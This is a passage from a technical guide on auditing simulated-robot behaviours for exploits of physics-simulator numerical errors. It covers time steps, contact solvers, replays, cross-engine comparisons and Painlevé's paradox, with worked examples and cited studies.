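An auditor who optimizes again should therefore hold the control step fixed, as in a rerun. Starting a second search from the original behaviour also helps. If the score drops but recovers after a little more training, there is a sound behaviour close to the exploit. The auditor must then test the new behaviour separately, as Hager's example shows.

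### Gradients that stay wrong at every step size

Some optimizers use a differentiable simulator, which calculates gradients: how the outcome would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. The optimizer then moves the parameters in the direction that improves the score. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues point out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) that with hard contact, where the exact equations do not allow bodies to overlap, smaller time steps make the simulated motion more accurate but do not improve these gradients.

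A bouncing ball shows how both can be true. In this example there is no gravity, and the ball starts 1 m above the floor, moves down at 2 m/s and bounces without losing speed. After 1.2 s it is at a height of 1.4 m. If it starts 1 mm higher, it reaches the floor later and ends 1 mm lower, so the true gradient of the final height with respect to the starting height is −1.

Suppose the simulator checks for contact once per step and reverses the ball's velocity if the ball is below the floor. With a step of 0.03 s, the reversal happens when the ball is 2 cm below the floor, and the ball ends at 1.36 m. With a step of 0.003 s it ends at 1.396 m, so the motion is converging to the right answer. But at either step size, if the ball starts 1 mm higher, the reversal still happens at the same step, so the ball stays 1 mm higher throughout and ends 1 mm higher. The simulated gradient is +1, which has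 the wrong sign, and reducing the step size doesn't change it.

The gradient leaves out the part of the response that comes from jumps, because it describes only an infinitesimal change. Whenever the starting height rises far enough to delay the reversal by one step, the final height drops by 12 cm at the large time step and by 1.2 cm at the small one.

An optimizer that compares whole trials includes the jumps in outcome when it estimates a slope. For two starting heights 10 cm apart, the estimate is the difference in outcome divided by 10 cm. At a time step of 0.03 s, the outcome jumps once or twice over that distance, giving an estimate of −0.2 or −1.4. At 0.003 s, it jumps 16 or 17 times by smaller amounts, giving −0.92 or −1.04, close to the true slope of −1. Methods that estimate a direction from many varied trials can therefore benefit from a smaller step in cases where gradient-based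 methods don't.

Schwarke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with both gradient-based and sampling-based methods. Policies trained on gradients through a hard contact model placed their feet in unreasonable patterns and sometimes failed. With a soft, spring-like contact model, the gradients were useful, but the robot learned to hop. Sampling-based training with hard contact produced stable gaits, and so did gradients through a third contact model, which replaces the sudden onset of the contact force with a smooth curve.

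A poor result from a fresh gradient-based search at a small step is therefore weak evidence against the original behaviour. Smoothing the contact also changes the modelled physics, because the floor starts to push on the foot slightly before they touch. A refinement test of a policy trained with smoothed contact should keep the smoothing fixed, and a separate run with hard contact can show how much the policy depended on the smoothing.

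### Replays that fail sound behaviour

A successful open-loop replay is strong evidence that the behaviour doesn't exploit numerical errors, because the same commands at the same times produce the same result with less error. A failed replay is harder to interpret, because many tasks are unstable without feedback.

Suppose a policy balances a 1 m pole, hinged at its foot with a weight at the top, in a coarse-step simulation with gravity of 10 m/s². Near the upright position, a small difference in lean between two simulations given the same actions grows by a factor of about e^(3.16t)/2 after t seconds. If the pole starts with an extra lean of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) at the finer step and the auditor replays the recorded actions, the extra lean is 16 degrees after 2 s, and the pole is horizontal after about 2.6 s. Rerunning the policy would correct the lean at once.

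This is familiar in biomechanics, where researchers simulate a skeleton driven by recorded muscle signals. The manual for OpenSim, a widely used simulator of human movement, warns in *Forward Dynamics Best Practices* that open-loop simulations tend to drift because integration errors accumulate. *Converting Biomechanical Models from OpenSim to MuJoCo* (2020) compares simulations of the same musculoskeletal model in two engines. The motions diverged, and tuning the model's parameters could not prevent it, but minor corrections to the muscle activations made the two simulations almost identical. Two engines normally differ more than two step sizes do, so this is a severe test of whether small corrections can restore a replay. An audit can also use the size of the correction. If a replay goes wrong and a tiny adjustment of the actions restores it, an exploit is an unlikely explanation.

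To limit drift, the OpenSim manual recommends simulating a shorter interval. An auditor can cut the recording into pieces of, for example, 0.2 s, re-simulate each from its recorded starting state, and compare its final state with the recorded one. Over 0.2 s the pole's lean grows by only about 21%, so a large gap at the end of a piece suggests a cause within that piece. The comparison also shows which moments of the behaviour produced the gain.

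Each piece has to start from a state that numerical error hasn't already corrupted. The falling ball in the first section started with 10 joules when it was released from 1 m, but at the coarse step it was deep in the floor before the spring had slowed it. If a piece begins there, the finer simulation starts with 24.5 joules, and even an exact integrator would send the ball up to 2.45 m. The auditor would see a high bounce in both simulations and miss the exploit. Starting the piece while the ball is still in the air avoids this.

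The result of a replay also depends on which actions the auditor replays. Some policies, such as the humanoid's, output desired joint positions. If the auditor replays these, the low-level controller still corrects errors at each joint, though it can't restore the robot's balance. Replaying the torques instead removes this feedback and makes a fall much more likely.

### Reruns that hide an exploit

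The policy can adapt in a closed-loop rerun, so the rerun rarely fails a sound behaviour merely because of drift, but adaptation can also hide a problem. In Hager's example, the rerun reduced the cost of the exploit from about 145 to 10.5, and the fault shows up only in the control cost. If the task had penalized only the state, the rerun would have looked excellent, because the first pulse brings the state close to 0 and feedback holds it there.

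Similarly, a walking policy might gain speed at the coarse time step from its feet sinking into the ground, walk normally at the finer one, and pass a lenient threshold both times. The switch would show up in the energy and contact forces.

Closed-loop reruns can also make a sound policy fail if its inputs depend on the physics step. Suppose a 1 kg foot lands at 4.5 m/s and a hard-contact simulator stops it within one physics step. The impulse is 4.5 newton-seconds whatever the step size. If the program divides the impulse by the step to get a force, the policy receives 90 newtons at a step of 0.05 s and 900 newtons at 0.005 s. A policy not trained on forces that large may stumble, although the foot's motion is almost the same. Averaging the force over the original 0.05 s before passing it to the policy removes the difference.

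Comparing the replay with the rerun helps to separate these cases. If the replay succeeds and the rerun fails, the commands still work in the more accurate physics, and the policy's inputs are the first thing to check. If the replay fails and the rerun succeeds, the task may simply need feedback, or the policy may have switched to a different way of scoring. Replaying short pieces and checking the energy record can usually distinguish these two explanations.

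### The Learning to Run competition

A 2017 competition to make a simulated human run unintentionally included a closed-loop rerun. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) describes the set-up. Entrants wrote controllers for 18 muscles of an OpenSim model, which made a new decision every 10 ms for up to 10 s and were scored mainly on distance covered. Entrants trained the controllers on their own computers, but for grading, a remote simulator sent the controller the state at each decision and waited for its next action, so the policy chose its actions afresh.

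OpenSim was roughly 1,600 times slower than the MuJoCo humanoid simulations common in reinforcement learning, according to Computer Vision News (2018), so entrants had a reason to trade accuracy for speed. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik (2017), in *our nips 2017 learning to run approach*, report that a single episode could take more than a minute and that the simulator used about 99% of their computing time. They adopted a line of code, posted by another entrant, that loosened the integrator's accuracy setting to 3%, and their simulations ran about three times faster.

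The grading server kept the default of 0.1%, which is 30 times tighter. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik worried during the competition that the mismatch would cause trouble, but noticed no significant difference in the scores. They finished 22nd with 18.62 m.

So at least one team trained with a looser tolerance than the grader's, and its score appears to have held up. The evidence is thin, since it is the entrants' own impression and they describe no comparison of the same policy on the same course at both settings. They also did not know the final course, which had ten obstacles where the earlier round had three, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss. Their runner was also slow. The winning entry covered 45.96 m, and this account does not show what a runner that close to the limit would have lost.

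Newer software gives less reason to loosen the tolerance. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) implements OpenSim's muscle and physics algorithms on graphics processors, with an integrator that adjusts its step separately for each simulated runner. The rate varies between 30 and 10,000 steps per second, and the steps are longest when there is little contact, as when the sprinter is in the air. The paper reports up to ten times the total throughput of a fixed step chosen for comparable accuracy, and one hour of computing yields about 41 days of simulated running.

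## Which exploits do a smaller step, a tighter solver and a different engine expose?

Different checks expose different numerical errors. A smaller physics step reduces the energy that a coarse integrator adds, but it can make the simulator push overlapping bodies apart harder. A tighter contact solver does not stop a ball from passing through a wall if the simulator never detects the collision.

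### How each kind of error responds

Suppose a spoon handle falls at 3 m/s onto a wire, and both are 2 mm thick. They overlap for 4 mm of travel. In a 10 ms step the handle moves 3 cm, so the simulator registers the collision in only about 13% of such falls. In the rest, the handle passes through the wire, which is called tunneling. In a 1 ms step the handle moves 3 mm and cannot skip the overlap. (Even then, an engine that separates bodies by the shortest route may push the handle out below the wire.) Tunneling therefore ends abruptly as the step shrinks, and a behaviour that needs it, such as throwing a ball through a wall, loses its whole score at once. More solver passes make no difference, because the solver works only on detected contacts. A second engine helps if it has continuous collision detection, which checks the path between steps as well as the positions at each step.

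The energy that explicit integrators and stiff contact springs add fades more gradually as the step shrinks. Kurtz and Castro simulated a 0.1 kg ball dropped from 1 m onto a soft floor without damping, and it bounced 11 times in ten seconds. As they reduced the step, the energy error shrank in proportion to the step with a first-order method and to its square with a second-order one. At that stiffness each contact lasts about 31 ms, long enough for several steps of a few milliseconds. The error changes much less regularly with step size when a step is as long as the contact. Solver settings don't matter if the contact force is computed directly from a spring formula.

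Some resting contacts switch on and off between time steps. A contact that is active every other step vibrates at 100 Hz with a 5 ms step and at 200 Hz with a 2.5 ms step. A physical vibration keeps its frequency, so a peak in the force record whose frequency changes with the step size is an artifact. A common cause is Baumgarte stabilization, which increases the solver's impulse by an amount proportional to the overlap. Box2D (2024), a physics engine project for two-dimensional games, describes the method as crude but light on computation, and warns that it can create energy and jitter without careful tuning. A simulated walker could use this jitter to drift without walking.

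Overlap at the start of a simulation is more dangerous than overlap caused by fast motion. If the solver removes an overlap d within one step of length h, the bodies separate at a speed of d/h. For an overlap of 1 mm, this is 0.1 m/s at a step of 10 ms, 1 m/s at 1 ms and 10 m/s at 0.1 ms, which is enough to throw a body 5 m high. Macklin, Storey and colleagues (2019) describe this popping in *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* and prevent it by capping the separation speed. An optimizer that can choose the starting pose could use the popping to jump, and without a cap its score would rise each time the step was reduced. When fast motion causes the overlap, a body moving at speed v sinks in by at most v·h per step, so d/h never exceeds v.

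Implicit integrators calculate forces from the state at the end of the step, which keeps stiff systems stable but drains energy. For the oscillator that gained energy under explicit Euler, a step of implicit Euler is an explicit step run backwards, so the energy shrinks by the same factor by which it grew before. After one second the oscillator keeps 37% of its energy at a 10 ms step, 90% at 1 ms and 99% at 0.1 ms. An optimizer can exploit this damping wherever the task rewards stillness, for example in a landing that should wobble and doesn't. The wobble returns at a smaller step but not with more solver passes, because a fully converged implicit step is just as damped.

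A contact solver that stops too early returns forces that don't balance the loads. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, point out that Bullet, a computer animation simulator that many roboticists use, may return an intermediate result when it reaches its maximum number of iterations. Drake, a simulator built for robotics, and MuJoCo solve their contact problems accurately at every step. The symptoms of an unconverged solver include sagging stacks and joints that separate. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) explains that many game engines store the position of each body separately and rely on the solver to hold the joints together. An arm in such an engine can gain reach by stretching, which cannot happen in an engine that stores joint angles.

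| Error an optimizer can use | Smaller step | Tighter solver | Another integrator or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through thin objects | Stops abruptly | No change | Differs if the engine checks the path between steps |
| Energy from explicit integration or stiff contact springs | Fades | No change for plain spring forces | An implicit integrator removes the gain |
| Jitter tied to the step | Frequency rises, motion usually shrinks | May shrink | Frequency usually changes |
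| Launch from an initial overlap | Grows unless the engine caps the speed | No cure | Depends on how the engine removes overlap |
| Damping from implicit integration | Fades, so motion lasts longer | Little change | An explicit or higher-order integrator preserves the motion |
| Unconverged contact forces | Usually shrink | Disappear | Differ if the other solver converges |

An engine can also refine the step automatically when the energy looks wrong. *Alloy* (2026) describes a robot-learning engine that couples separate solvers for different materials, such as liquids and solids. The engine divides each control period, for example 10 ms, into shorter exchanges between the solvers and adds up the work done across each interface. If that work is out of proportion to the energy of the simulated world, the engine reruns the whole control period with a finer step. At first it reruns only that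 world, and the others in the batch keep their results. During training, this could stop an optimizer from exploiting the false energy, although the check covers only energy that appears between two solvers.

### More solver passes or more substeps?

An auditor with limited computing time can use it for more solver passes per step or for more, shorter steps. Macklin and colleagues compared the two using similar amounts of computation. In one test, they hung a weight from a chain of 20 particles with 1 cm links, giving a mass ratio of 1 to 100,000. The largest error in the bottom particle's position was 322.1 m with one step per frame and 100 passes, and 3.2 m with 100 substeps of one pass each. Both errors are far larger than the chain's length of about 20 cm, so even a hundredfold improvement can leave the result useless.

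A rough calculation for a heavy weight on a single light link shows where the factor of 100 comes from. In a step of length h, gravity moves the weight down by gh². Each solver pass then lifts it by a small fraction c of the current stretch s. With k passes per step, the weight hangs still when the passes undo the fall, so

k · c · s = g · h², which gives s = g · h² / (k · c)

Using 100 passes divides the stretch by 100. Using 100 substeps with one pass each divides h² by 10,000.

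The result held for other objects. A chain of rigid bodies with a mass ratio of 1 to 1,000 visibly separated at the joints with 100 passes (4 ms per frame) and still stretched with 500 passes (17 ms), but it stayed stiff with 100 substeps (6 ms). A soft beam fixed at one end sagged to the ground with 100 passes but held itself up with 100 substeps, although the modelled material was the same.

An auditor could easily mistake the chain with 500 passes for a converged one, because a fivefold increase in passes changed its behaviour only modestly. Checking how far the joints and contacts still violate their constraints is safer. Shrinking the step while keeping the same number of passes per step exposes a poorly converged solver better than adding passes does. But it also reduces integration error, so a separate run with many more passes at the original step is still useful for finding the cause.

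Later work mostly supports short steps. *The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation* (2023) favours them for simulated robot manipulation because contact forces converge faster and stay physically feasible. *XPBI* (2024), which simulates materials that deform permanently, held the remaining solver error fixed and counted the passes needed for one second of motion. For stiff materials, larger steps needed more passes in total. But very small steps also raised the total, because every step needs at least one pass. The Box2D project compared eight solvers and chose one with substeps for its next version. It also noted that a fair comparison should give most of the solvers without substeps six or eight passes for every four substeps, because a substep takes more computation than a pass.

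The advantage of substeps is smaller for forces that depend on velocity, such as damping. Macklin and colleagues explain that the velocity error falls only in proportion to the step size, while the position error falls with the square of the step size.

Adding substeps may also fail to make collision detection more frequent. To save time, Macklin and colleagues detect collisions once per frame and reuse the list of contacts in every substep. They predict each body's path over the whole frame and add a safety margin, but a body that changes course can still miss a contact until the next frame. Box2D tracks known contact points through the substeps without searching for new ones. In engines like these, adding substeps is a poor test for tunneling, and the auditor has to shorten the full physics step.

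In other engines, tightening the solver also shortens the effective time step. *Isaac Gym* (2021), the paper on the Nvidia simulator, describes a solver that advances the bodies by dt/N after each of its N passes. According to the paper, this has the same effect on convergence as substepping, with almost no extra computation. Doubling the number of passes also halves the solver's effective step, so the auditor cannot treat a tighter solver and a smaller step as independent checks.

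### A dish rack, a suction gripper and a peg

Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC, their integrator with error control, on a kitchen task where tunneling and jitter can easily occur. An operator steered a real two-armed robot as it dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then emptied the bin over a wire dish rack. Kurtz and Castro replayed the recorded joint movements in simulation, with a stiff controller tracking them, and looked for objects that rattled or passed through each other.

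| Setting | Speed (100% = real time) | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |
| Error control, accuracy 10⁻¹ | 218% | Yes |
| Error control, accuracy 10⁻² | 463% | Yes |
| Error control, accuracy 10⁻³ | 342% | No |
| Error control, accuracy 10⁻⁴ | 132% | No |

The loosest clean setting with error control ran about 16 times as fast as the largest clean fixed step. The integrator took long steps during the slow motion that makes up most of the task, and shortened them when the objects hit the rack. The coarsest setting in each group was slower than the next coarsest, perhaps because objects stuck inside each other give the solver more work.

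CENIC's accuracy setting is roughly a length in metres, so 10⁻³ means about 1 mm. Kurtz and Castro recommend a value slightly smaller than the smallest feature that matters in the scene, which is a sensible starting point for an auditor's refinement test on thin parts. They caution that CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart.

This evidence comes from one recorded task, and Kurtz and Castro judged the artifacts by eye. Even the clean simulation did not match the real objects' paths exactly, which they attribute to chaotic motion and to replaying the movements without feedback. More importantly for an audit, a human operator chose the movements and had no reward for causing artifacts. If ordinary handling produces artifacts at 2 ms, an optimizer that gains from them could probably find some at settings that looked clean here.

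Their suction gripper fails more dramatically. It has an array of bellows, each a light cylinder on a spring, and each bellow pulls on nearby objects with a force of

f = max(0, 50 N · (1 − φ / 4 cm))

where φ is the distance to the object, with a negative sign when the two overlap. At a fixed step of 10 ms, the simulator calculates this pull at the start of the step and holds it until the end. If a bellow weighed 10 g (an invented figure), 50 N would bring it to 50 m/s within one step. After half a second of simulated time, the box that the gripper should have lifted was deep inside it. As written, the formula makes matters worse, because φ is then negative and the pull exceeds 50 N. At 4 cm of overlap it would be 100 N.

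CENIC simulated the gripper correctly at an accuracy of 10⁻³, but it both adapts its step and treats the suction force implicitly, estimating how the pull will change during the step. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a smaller fixed step alone would have achieved. An auditor faces the same problem with any custom force, such as suction, magnets or a home-made muscle model, because the engine's own contact solver may be accurate while the added force goes a whole step without being updated.

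The peg experiment shows why it helps to record contact forces as well as positions. A 1 × 1 × 8 cm peg sits between two fixed fingers whose gap is 0.01 mm too narrow for it. The gripper slides down and hits the ground, and the peg should stay wedged. Kurtz and Castro simulated this with CENIC and with a third-order Runge–Kutta integrator, both with error control at an accuracy of 10⁻³. CENIC's contact forces were smooth. The Runge–Kutta forces were noisy, but the peg's position looked right until the gripper dropped it later in the simulation.

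An auditor who compared only positions over a short stretch would have missed the fault. For grasping, Erez and colleagues measure the largest time step at which the object stays in the hand for the entire simulation. This measure would catch the drop.

### Why a second engine can't settle the matter

The comparison is cleaner when the integrator changes but the equations stay the same. For the oscillator, explicit Euler adds energy and implicit Euler removes it, so a score that stays about the same under both probably depends little on either error.

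A different engine may use the same kind of integrator. Erez and colleagues note that the contact methods in all five engines they compared (Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX) are based on first-order Euler steps. Switching engines changes most other things, including the contact model, the solver, the collision code and the default stiffness. Kurtz and Castro dropped an unpowered model of Spot, a four-legged robot, in both CENIC and MuJoCo with a 1 ms step. With default parameters, it sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in CENIC. Kurtz and Castro attribute such differences to the choice of parameters. A gait that benefits from sinking feet would therefore score differently in the two engines even at the same step size.

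To separate the two kinds of error, Erez and colleagues compared each engine with itself. They simulated a grasping hand, a falling humanoid, a swinging chain and a pile of capsules with a step of 1/64 ms, and used the result as that engine's reference. Then they doubled the step repeatedly up to 32 ms, restarted from points along the reference, and measured how far the motion deviated from it over short periods. MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests, and the game engines did best on the game-like ones. Erez and colleagues disclose that they develop MuJoCo, and the versions they tested are more than a decade old.

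Re-simulating at a smaller time step measures only numerical error, so it can't reveal physics that the engine leaves out. Erez and colleagues report that Havok and PhysX gained stability by ignoring Coriolis forces, the velocity-dependent forces that arise in rotating systems. If an optimizer found a spin that works only without those forces, the spin would still work at every smaller step in such an engine but would fail in one that includes them.

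Comparing engines wouldn't show which one was right. To check that, Acosta and colleagues used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They tuned each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to reproduce the recordings as closely as possible. For Cassie, they replayed the measured motor torques without a controller and compared the simulated and recorded motion over 50 ms around the landing.

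| Simulator | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) | Cube position error | Cube rotation error | Cassie landing error (weighted score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% of cube width | 16.5° | 38.0 |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% of cube width | 16.5° | Not tested |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% of cube width | 21.7° | 30.0 |

MuJoCo was the least accurate simulator on the cube but was more accurate than Drake on Cassie. The Cassie ranking is weak evidence about the engines, because MuJoCo's robot model included connecting rods that the Drake model approximated. Still, neither result would justify using one simulator as the standard for judging the other.

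The physics step explains little of the remaining error, since the cube simulations ran at 1,480 steps per second and smaller steps did not improve any simulator's predictions. The best-fitting friction values differ by a factor of 3.6 for the same cube on the same table, which suggests that the fitted friction was compensating for other faults in each contact model. Results from two engines may therefore differ more when the engines share a friction value than when each is tuned separately to the same recordings.

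Different engines can also share the same error. In some of the Cassie landings, the rear of the feet touched down first, and both simulators made the robot twist much more than it really did. Acosta and colleagues suggest that this happens because the simulators represent contact as forces at single points, which cannot resist twisting as a real patch of rubber does. A robust controller can also mask differences between engines. Erez and colleagues cite a comparison of four engines that found no significant differences because its walking controller, SIMBICON, was so robust to the choice of engine.

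An auditor should refine the time step within each engine before comparing their results. If the engines converge to different outcomes, they model the system differently, and only measurements of the real system can resolve the disagreement. If one engine's outcome keeps changing as the step shrinks, the disagreement is not yet a reason to doubt the other engine.

### Trying a policy in another simulator before hardware

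Robotics groups now often run a learned policy in a second simulator before they risk a robot. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) trained humanoid policies in Isaac Gym because it is fast, transferred them to MuJoCo without further training, and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid. It justifies this order by citing earlier work that found MuJoCo's dynamics more realistic than Isaac Gym's. Acosta and colleagues also found Isaac Gym quite inaccurate on their cube data, since users could not then adjust how soft its contacts were. But MuJoCo's own result on the cube shows that a policy's success in MuJoCo does not guarantee that its behaviour is realistic.

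Transferring a policy to a different engine is a closed-loop rerun in which almost all of the physics changes, so the policy's inputs need special care. A policy can fail in a new simulator merely because it receives its joint angles in a different order or with a different delay. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a collection of tools for training robots to imitate motion, removes this one common cause of false alarms by using the same observation and control code for its check between simulators and for the real robot.

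*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) goes further and trains a second policy. The first policy learns the behaviour in Isaac Lab, another Nvidia simulator. The second learns to imitate it in a MuJoCo model that the researchers had fitted to the real robot and validated against it. This filters out many exploits, because a motion that depends on an error in Isaac Lab would be hard to imitate under MuJoCo's physics. The second policy could still learn to exploit MuJoCo's own errors, but the reward for staying close to a reference motion leaves it less room to do so.

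In *HuGo* (2026), language models write control code for a Unitree G1 that has to move and handle objects, and the programs go straight from simulation to hardware. For each of two tasks, the researchers ran the three programs with the highest success rates in simulation 15 times each on the robot. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to its rate in simulation. Some of the others succeeded less often than they had in simulation.

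Ten successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 42% and 85%. The losses are also what one would expect from picking the top scorers of a search, some of which rank high because of luck or quirks of the simulator. But the only cause *HuGo* identifies is a modelling error. The low-level controller followed small velocity commands less reliably on the real robot than in simulation, and changing the step size would not have revealed that.

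## Why do many contact simulators not converge as the step shrinks?

In many contact simulators, the results do not approach a fixed value as the physics step shrinks. The step size may set how stiff a joint is or how fast overlapping bodies separate. The contact solver may stop before it reaches the answer. The equations for rigid bodies with friction may also have no solution, or several. An auditor who doesn't know about these causes is likely to mistake the changing results for a discretization exploit.

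### When the step size sets the stiffness

CENIC's joint end stops, which an earlier section described, get stiffer as the step shrinks, and so do the welds and other permanent links between bodies. Kurtz and Castro model each of these as a spring with just enough damping to prevent overshoot and a period of βh, where h is the step and β is typically 0.1. A spring with that period has the stiffness

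κ = 4π² · m / (β² · h²)

where m is the mass that the link has to move. (The formula printed in the paper has 4π² in the denominator, which doesn't match the stated period, but the dependence on h is the same.) For 1 kg and a step of 10 ms, κ is about 4 × 10⁷ newtons per metre, already stiffer than the 10⁷ that Kurtz and Castro give for steel.

As h approaches zero, κ grows without limit and the spring becomes a rigid stop. The stop also pushes too early, by a distance of βh/π times the approach speed. This distance is about 1 mm for a part moving at 3 m/s with a 10 ms step, and it shrinks with the step. So this model has a limit, although the equations are different at each step size.

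MuJoCo's contacts also behave like damped springs, but the user normally sets their time constant in seconds, so a smaller step does not change the model. However, if the time constant is shorter than two physics steps, MuJoCo raises it to two steps, because a stiffer spring could make the simulation unstable. The user can switch this safeguard off. Suppose a user leaves it on and asks for 5 ms. With a 4 ms step, the contact gets 8 ms, which makes it about 2.6 times softer than requested. With a 2 ms step, the minimum is 4 ms, so the contact gets the requested 5 ms, and further refinement no longer changes the model. An auditor who started at 4 ms would therefore see one jump in the results that integration error did not cause.

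Position-based dynamics, a method common in computer graphics, has no such threshold. In each step, the program lets the bodies move freely and then shifts them to satisfy the constraints. The user sets a stiffness between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the remaining error that each solver pass removes. Take the weight on a single link from the last section, with a setting of 0.1 and ten passes per step. After each step's fall of gh², the passes leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the stretch. The weight therefore hangs still at a stretch of

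s = g · h² · 0.35 / (1 − 0.35)

This is 0.54 mm at a step of 10 ms and 0.13 mm at 5 ms. Keeping the 10 ms step and doubling the passes gives 0.14 mm. Either change makes the link about four times as stiff, even though the stiffness setting is the same.

Miles Macklin, Matthias Müller and Nuttapong Chentanez published XPBD in 2016 to correct this. The user gives a stiffness in newtons per metre, and the program works out the correction a spring of that stiffness would produce in a step of length h. If the solver converges, the weight hangs at the same height at every step size.

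### Overlaps that turn into speed

Many simulators of rigid bodies impose a condition on the speed v at which two surfaces separate at the end of a step. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write it in the form

φ/h + v ≥ 0

where φ is the distance between the surfaces, negative if they overlap. The contact force can be positive only when the left side is exactly zero. This condition produces the popping that the last section described. For an overlap of 20 mm, it requires 5 m/s at a step of 4 ms and 20 m/s at 1 ms.

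Engines such as ODE and Bullet soften the condition with an error reduction parameter α, the fraction of the overlap that the solver tries to remove per step. This lowers the speed at which the body leaves, but that speed is still inversely proportional to the step. With α = 0.2, the body leaves at 1 m/s for a step of 4 ms and at 4 m/s for a step of 1 ms. It keeps that speed on later steps because the condition sets only a minimum speed.

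The separation speed settles if the correction removes overlap at a fixed rate per second. If the user lowers α in proportion to the step, from 0.2 at 4 ms to 0.05 at 1 ms, the body leaves at 1 m/s in both cases. MuJoCo's springs have a similar effect, as long as their time constant stays above the minimum. Capping the separation speed also works. With a cap of 1 m/s, the 20 mm overlap gives the same speed at every step below 20 ms. The runs then agree, but the speed comes from a setting rather than from the bodies' properties.

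Beker and colleagues point out that the correction disappears in continuous time, because an infinitesimal step would detect every overlap as it begins. An overlap in the starting pose is the exception, because it is the same at every step size.

An overlap can also appear suddenly when the collision routine switches to a different pair of surfaces or measures depth in a new direction. Beker and colleagues cite Kenny Erleben's comparison of eight methods of generating contact points between meshes, none of which was correct in all test cases. For behaviour involving sharp edges, it is worth logging the reported depth at every step, because a jump larger than the bodies could have moved in one step marks a contact whose separation speed may grow as the step shrinks.

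### A solver that stops early

When a solver stops early, a smaller step reduces the resulting error for steady loads, as with the hanging chain in the last section. An impact is different because the solver has to remove the same speed however short the step is.

Suppose a barbell has all its mass in two equal end weights, each 17.3 cm from its centre, and has two feet, each 10 cm from the centre. It falls flat at 1 m/s and lands on both feet at once, without bouncing. In the correct solution of the contact equations, both feet stop.

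A common kind of solver handles one contact at a time. It first pushes the left foot up until it stops. The same push slows the right foot from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s, because it lifts the whole barbell more than it turns it. The solver then stops the right foot, which leaves the left foot rising at 0.25 m/s. A second pass reduces the left foot's push and corrects the right foot again, which leaves the left foot rising at 0.0625 m/s. Each further pass divides this error by four.

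If the solver stops after one pass, the barbell rocks on its right foot and the left foot rises about 6 mm. This happens at steps of both 4 ms and 0.004 ms, because the impact equations contain impulses and velocities but not the step size h. Ten passes would make the error negligible here. Beker and colleagues note that solvers of this type converge slowly for large mass ratios and tall stacks, so other systems may need hundreds of passes.

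Simulators often stop the solver after a fixed number of passes when speed matters, and some need to for other reasons. Schwarke and colleagues fix the number so that they can calculate gradients through the solver's loop. CENIC instead sets the solver's tolerance to a thousandth of the accuracy the user requests, down to a minimum of 10⁻⁸, so an auditor who tightens the accuracy from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ also tightens the solver's tolerance. In an engine with a fixed count, the auditor has to raise the count separately.

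### Painlevé's paradox

Even a perfect solver can fail if the equations have no solution. Paul Painlevé described such a case in 1895, in which a uniform rod slides along the floor tip first, leaning back, like a stick of chalk pushed ahead of the hand. Friction pulls the tip backwards, which turns the rod so that the tip digs into the floor. The floor then has to push harder, which increases the friction.

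*Dynamics beyond dynamic jam; unfolding the Painlevé paradox singularity* (2017) describes the possible outcomes using two numbers. One is b, the vertical acceleration that the tip would have without any contact force. The other is p, the upward acceleration of the tip for each newton of force from the floor, including the effect of the friction that comes with it. The tip's vertical acceleration is therefore

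a = b + p · N

where N is the force from the floor, which can push but not pull. If the tip keeps sliding along the floor, a is zero and N = −b/p. For a uniform rod of mass m at an angle θ to the floor, with friction coefficient μ, working out the forces and the rotation gives

p = (1/m) · [1 + 3 cos θ · (cos θ − μ sin θ)]

At an angle of 63.4°, where the paradox needs the least friction, p is (1.6 − 1.2μ)/m. For a 1 kg rod that is not rotating, b is −10 m/s², and the floor pushes with 10 newtons at μ = 0.5, 25 newtons at μ = 1 and 250 newtons at μ = 1.3. At μ = 1.5, p is −0.2 and the formula gives −50 newtons, so the floor would have to pull the rod down. The tip can't lift off either, because without a contact force it accelerates into the floor, so no finite force satisfies the equations.

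Four combinations of signs are possible:

| p | b | What the equations allow |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The tip keeps sliding, with force −b/p |
| Positive | Positive | The tip lifts off |
| Negative | Positive | The tip lifts off, keeps sliding or receives an impulse |
| Negative | Negative | The tip receives an impulse |

An impulse resolves the last case by changing the rod's velocity instantly. This is called an impact without collision, because the tip is not moving towards the floor when it happens. Suppose the rod with μ = 1.5 slides at 1 m/s. An upward impulse of 0.256 newton-seconds, with a friction impulse 1.5 times as large, stops the sliding but leaves the tip moving into the floor at 5 cm/s. Less friction is then needed to hold the tip in place, and a further upward impulse of 0.044 newton-seconds brings its vertical speed back to zero, so the tip is at rest.

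A simulator that calculates impulses can therefore keep running where one that calculates forces would fail. As with the landing foot in an earlier section, the impulse approaches a limit as the step shrinks, but a force calculated by dividing the impulse by the step does not, so the auditor should compare impulses.

The third row of the table is a problem for any refinement test, because the equations don't determine what happens. If the rod with μ = 1.5 is 1 m long and rotates at about 5.2 radians per second, b is about +2 m/s². The tip may lift off at that acceleration, keep sliding under a force of 10 newtons, or jam. All three outcomes obey the laws of rigid bodies and friction.

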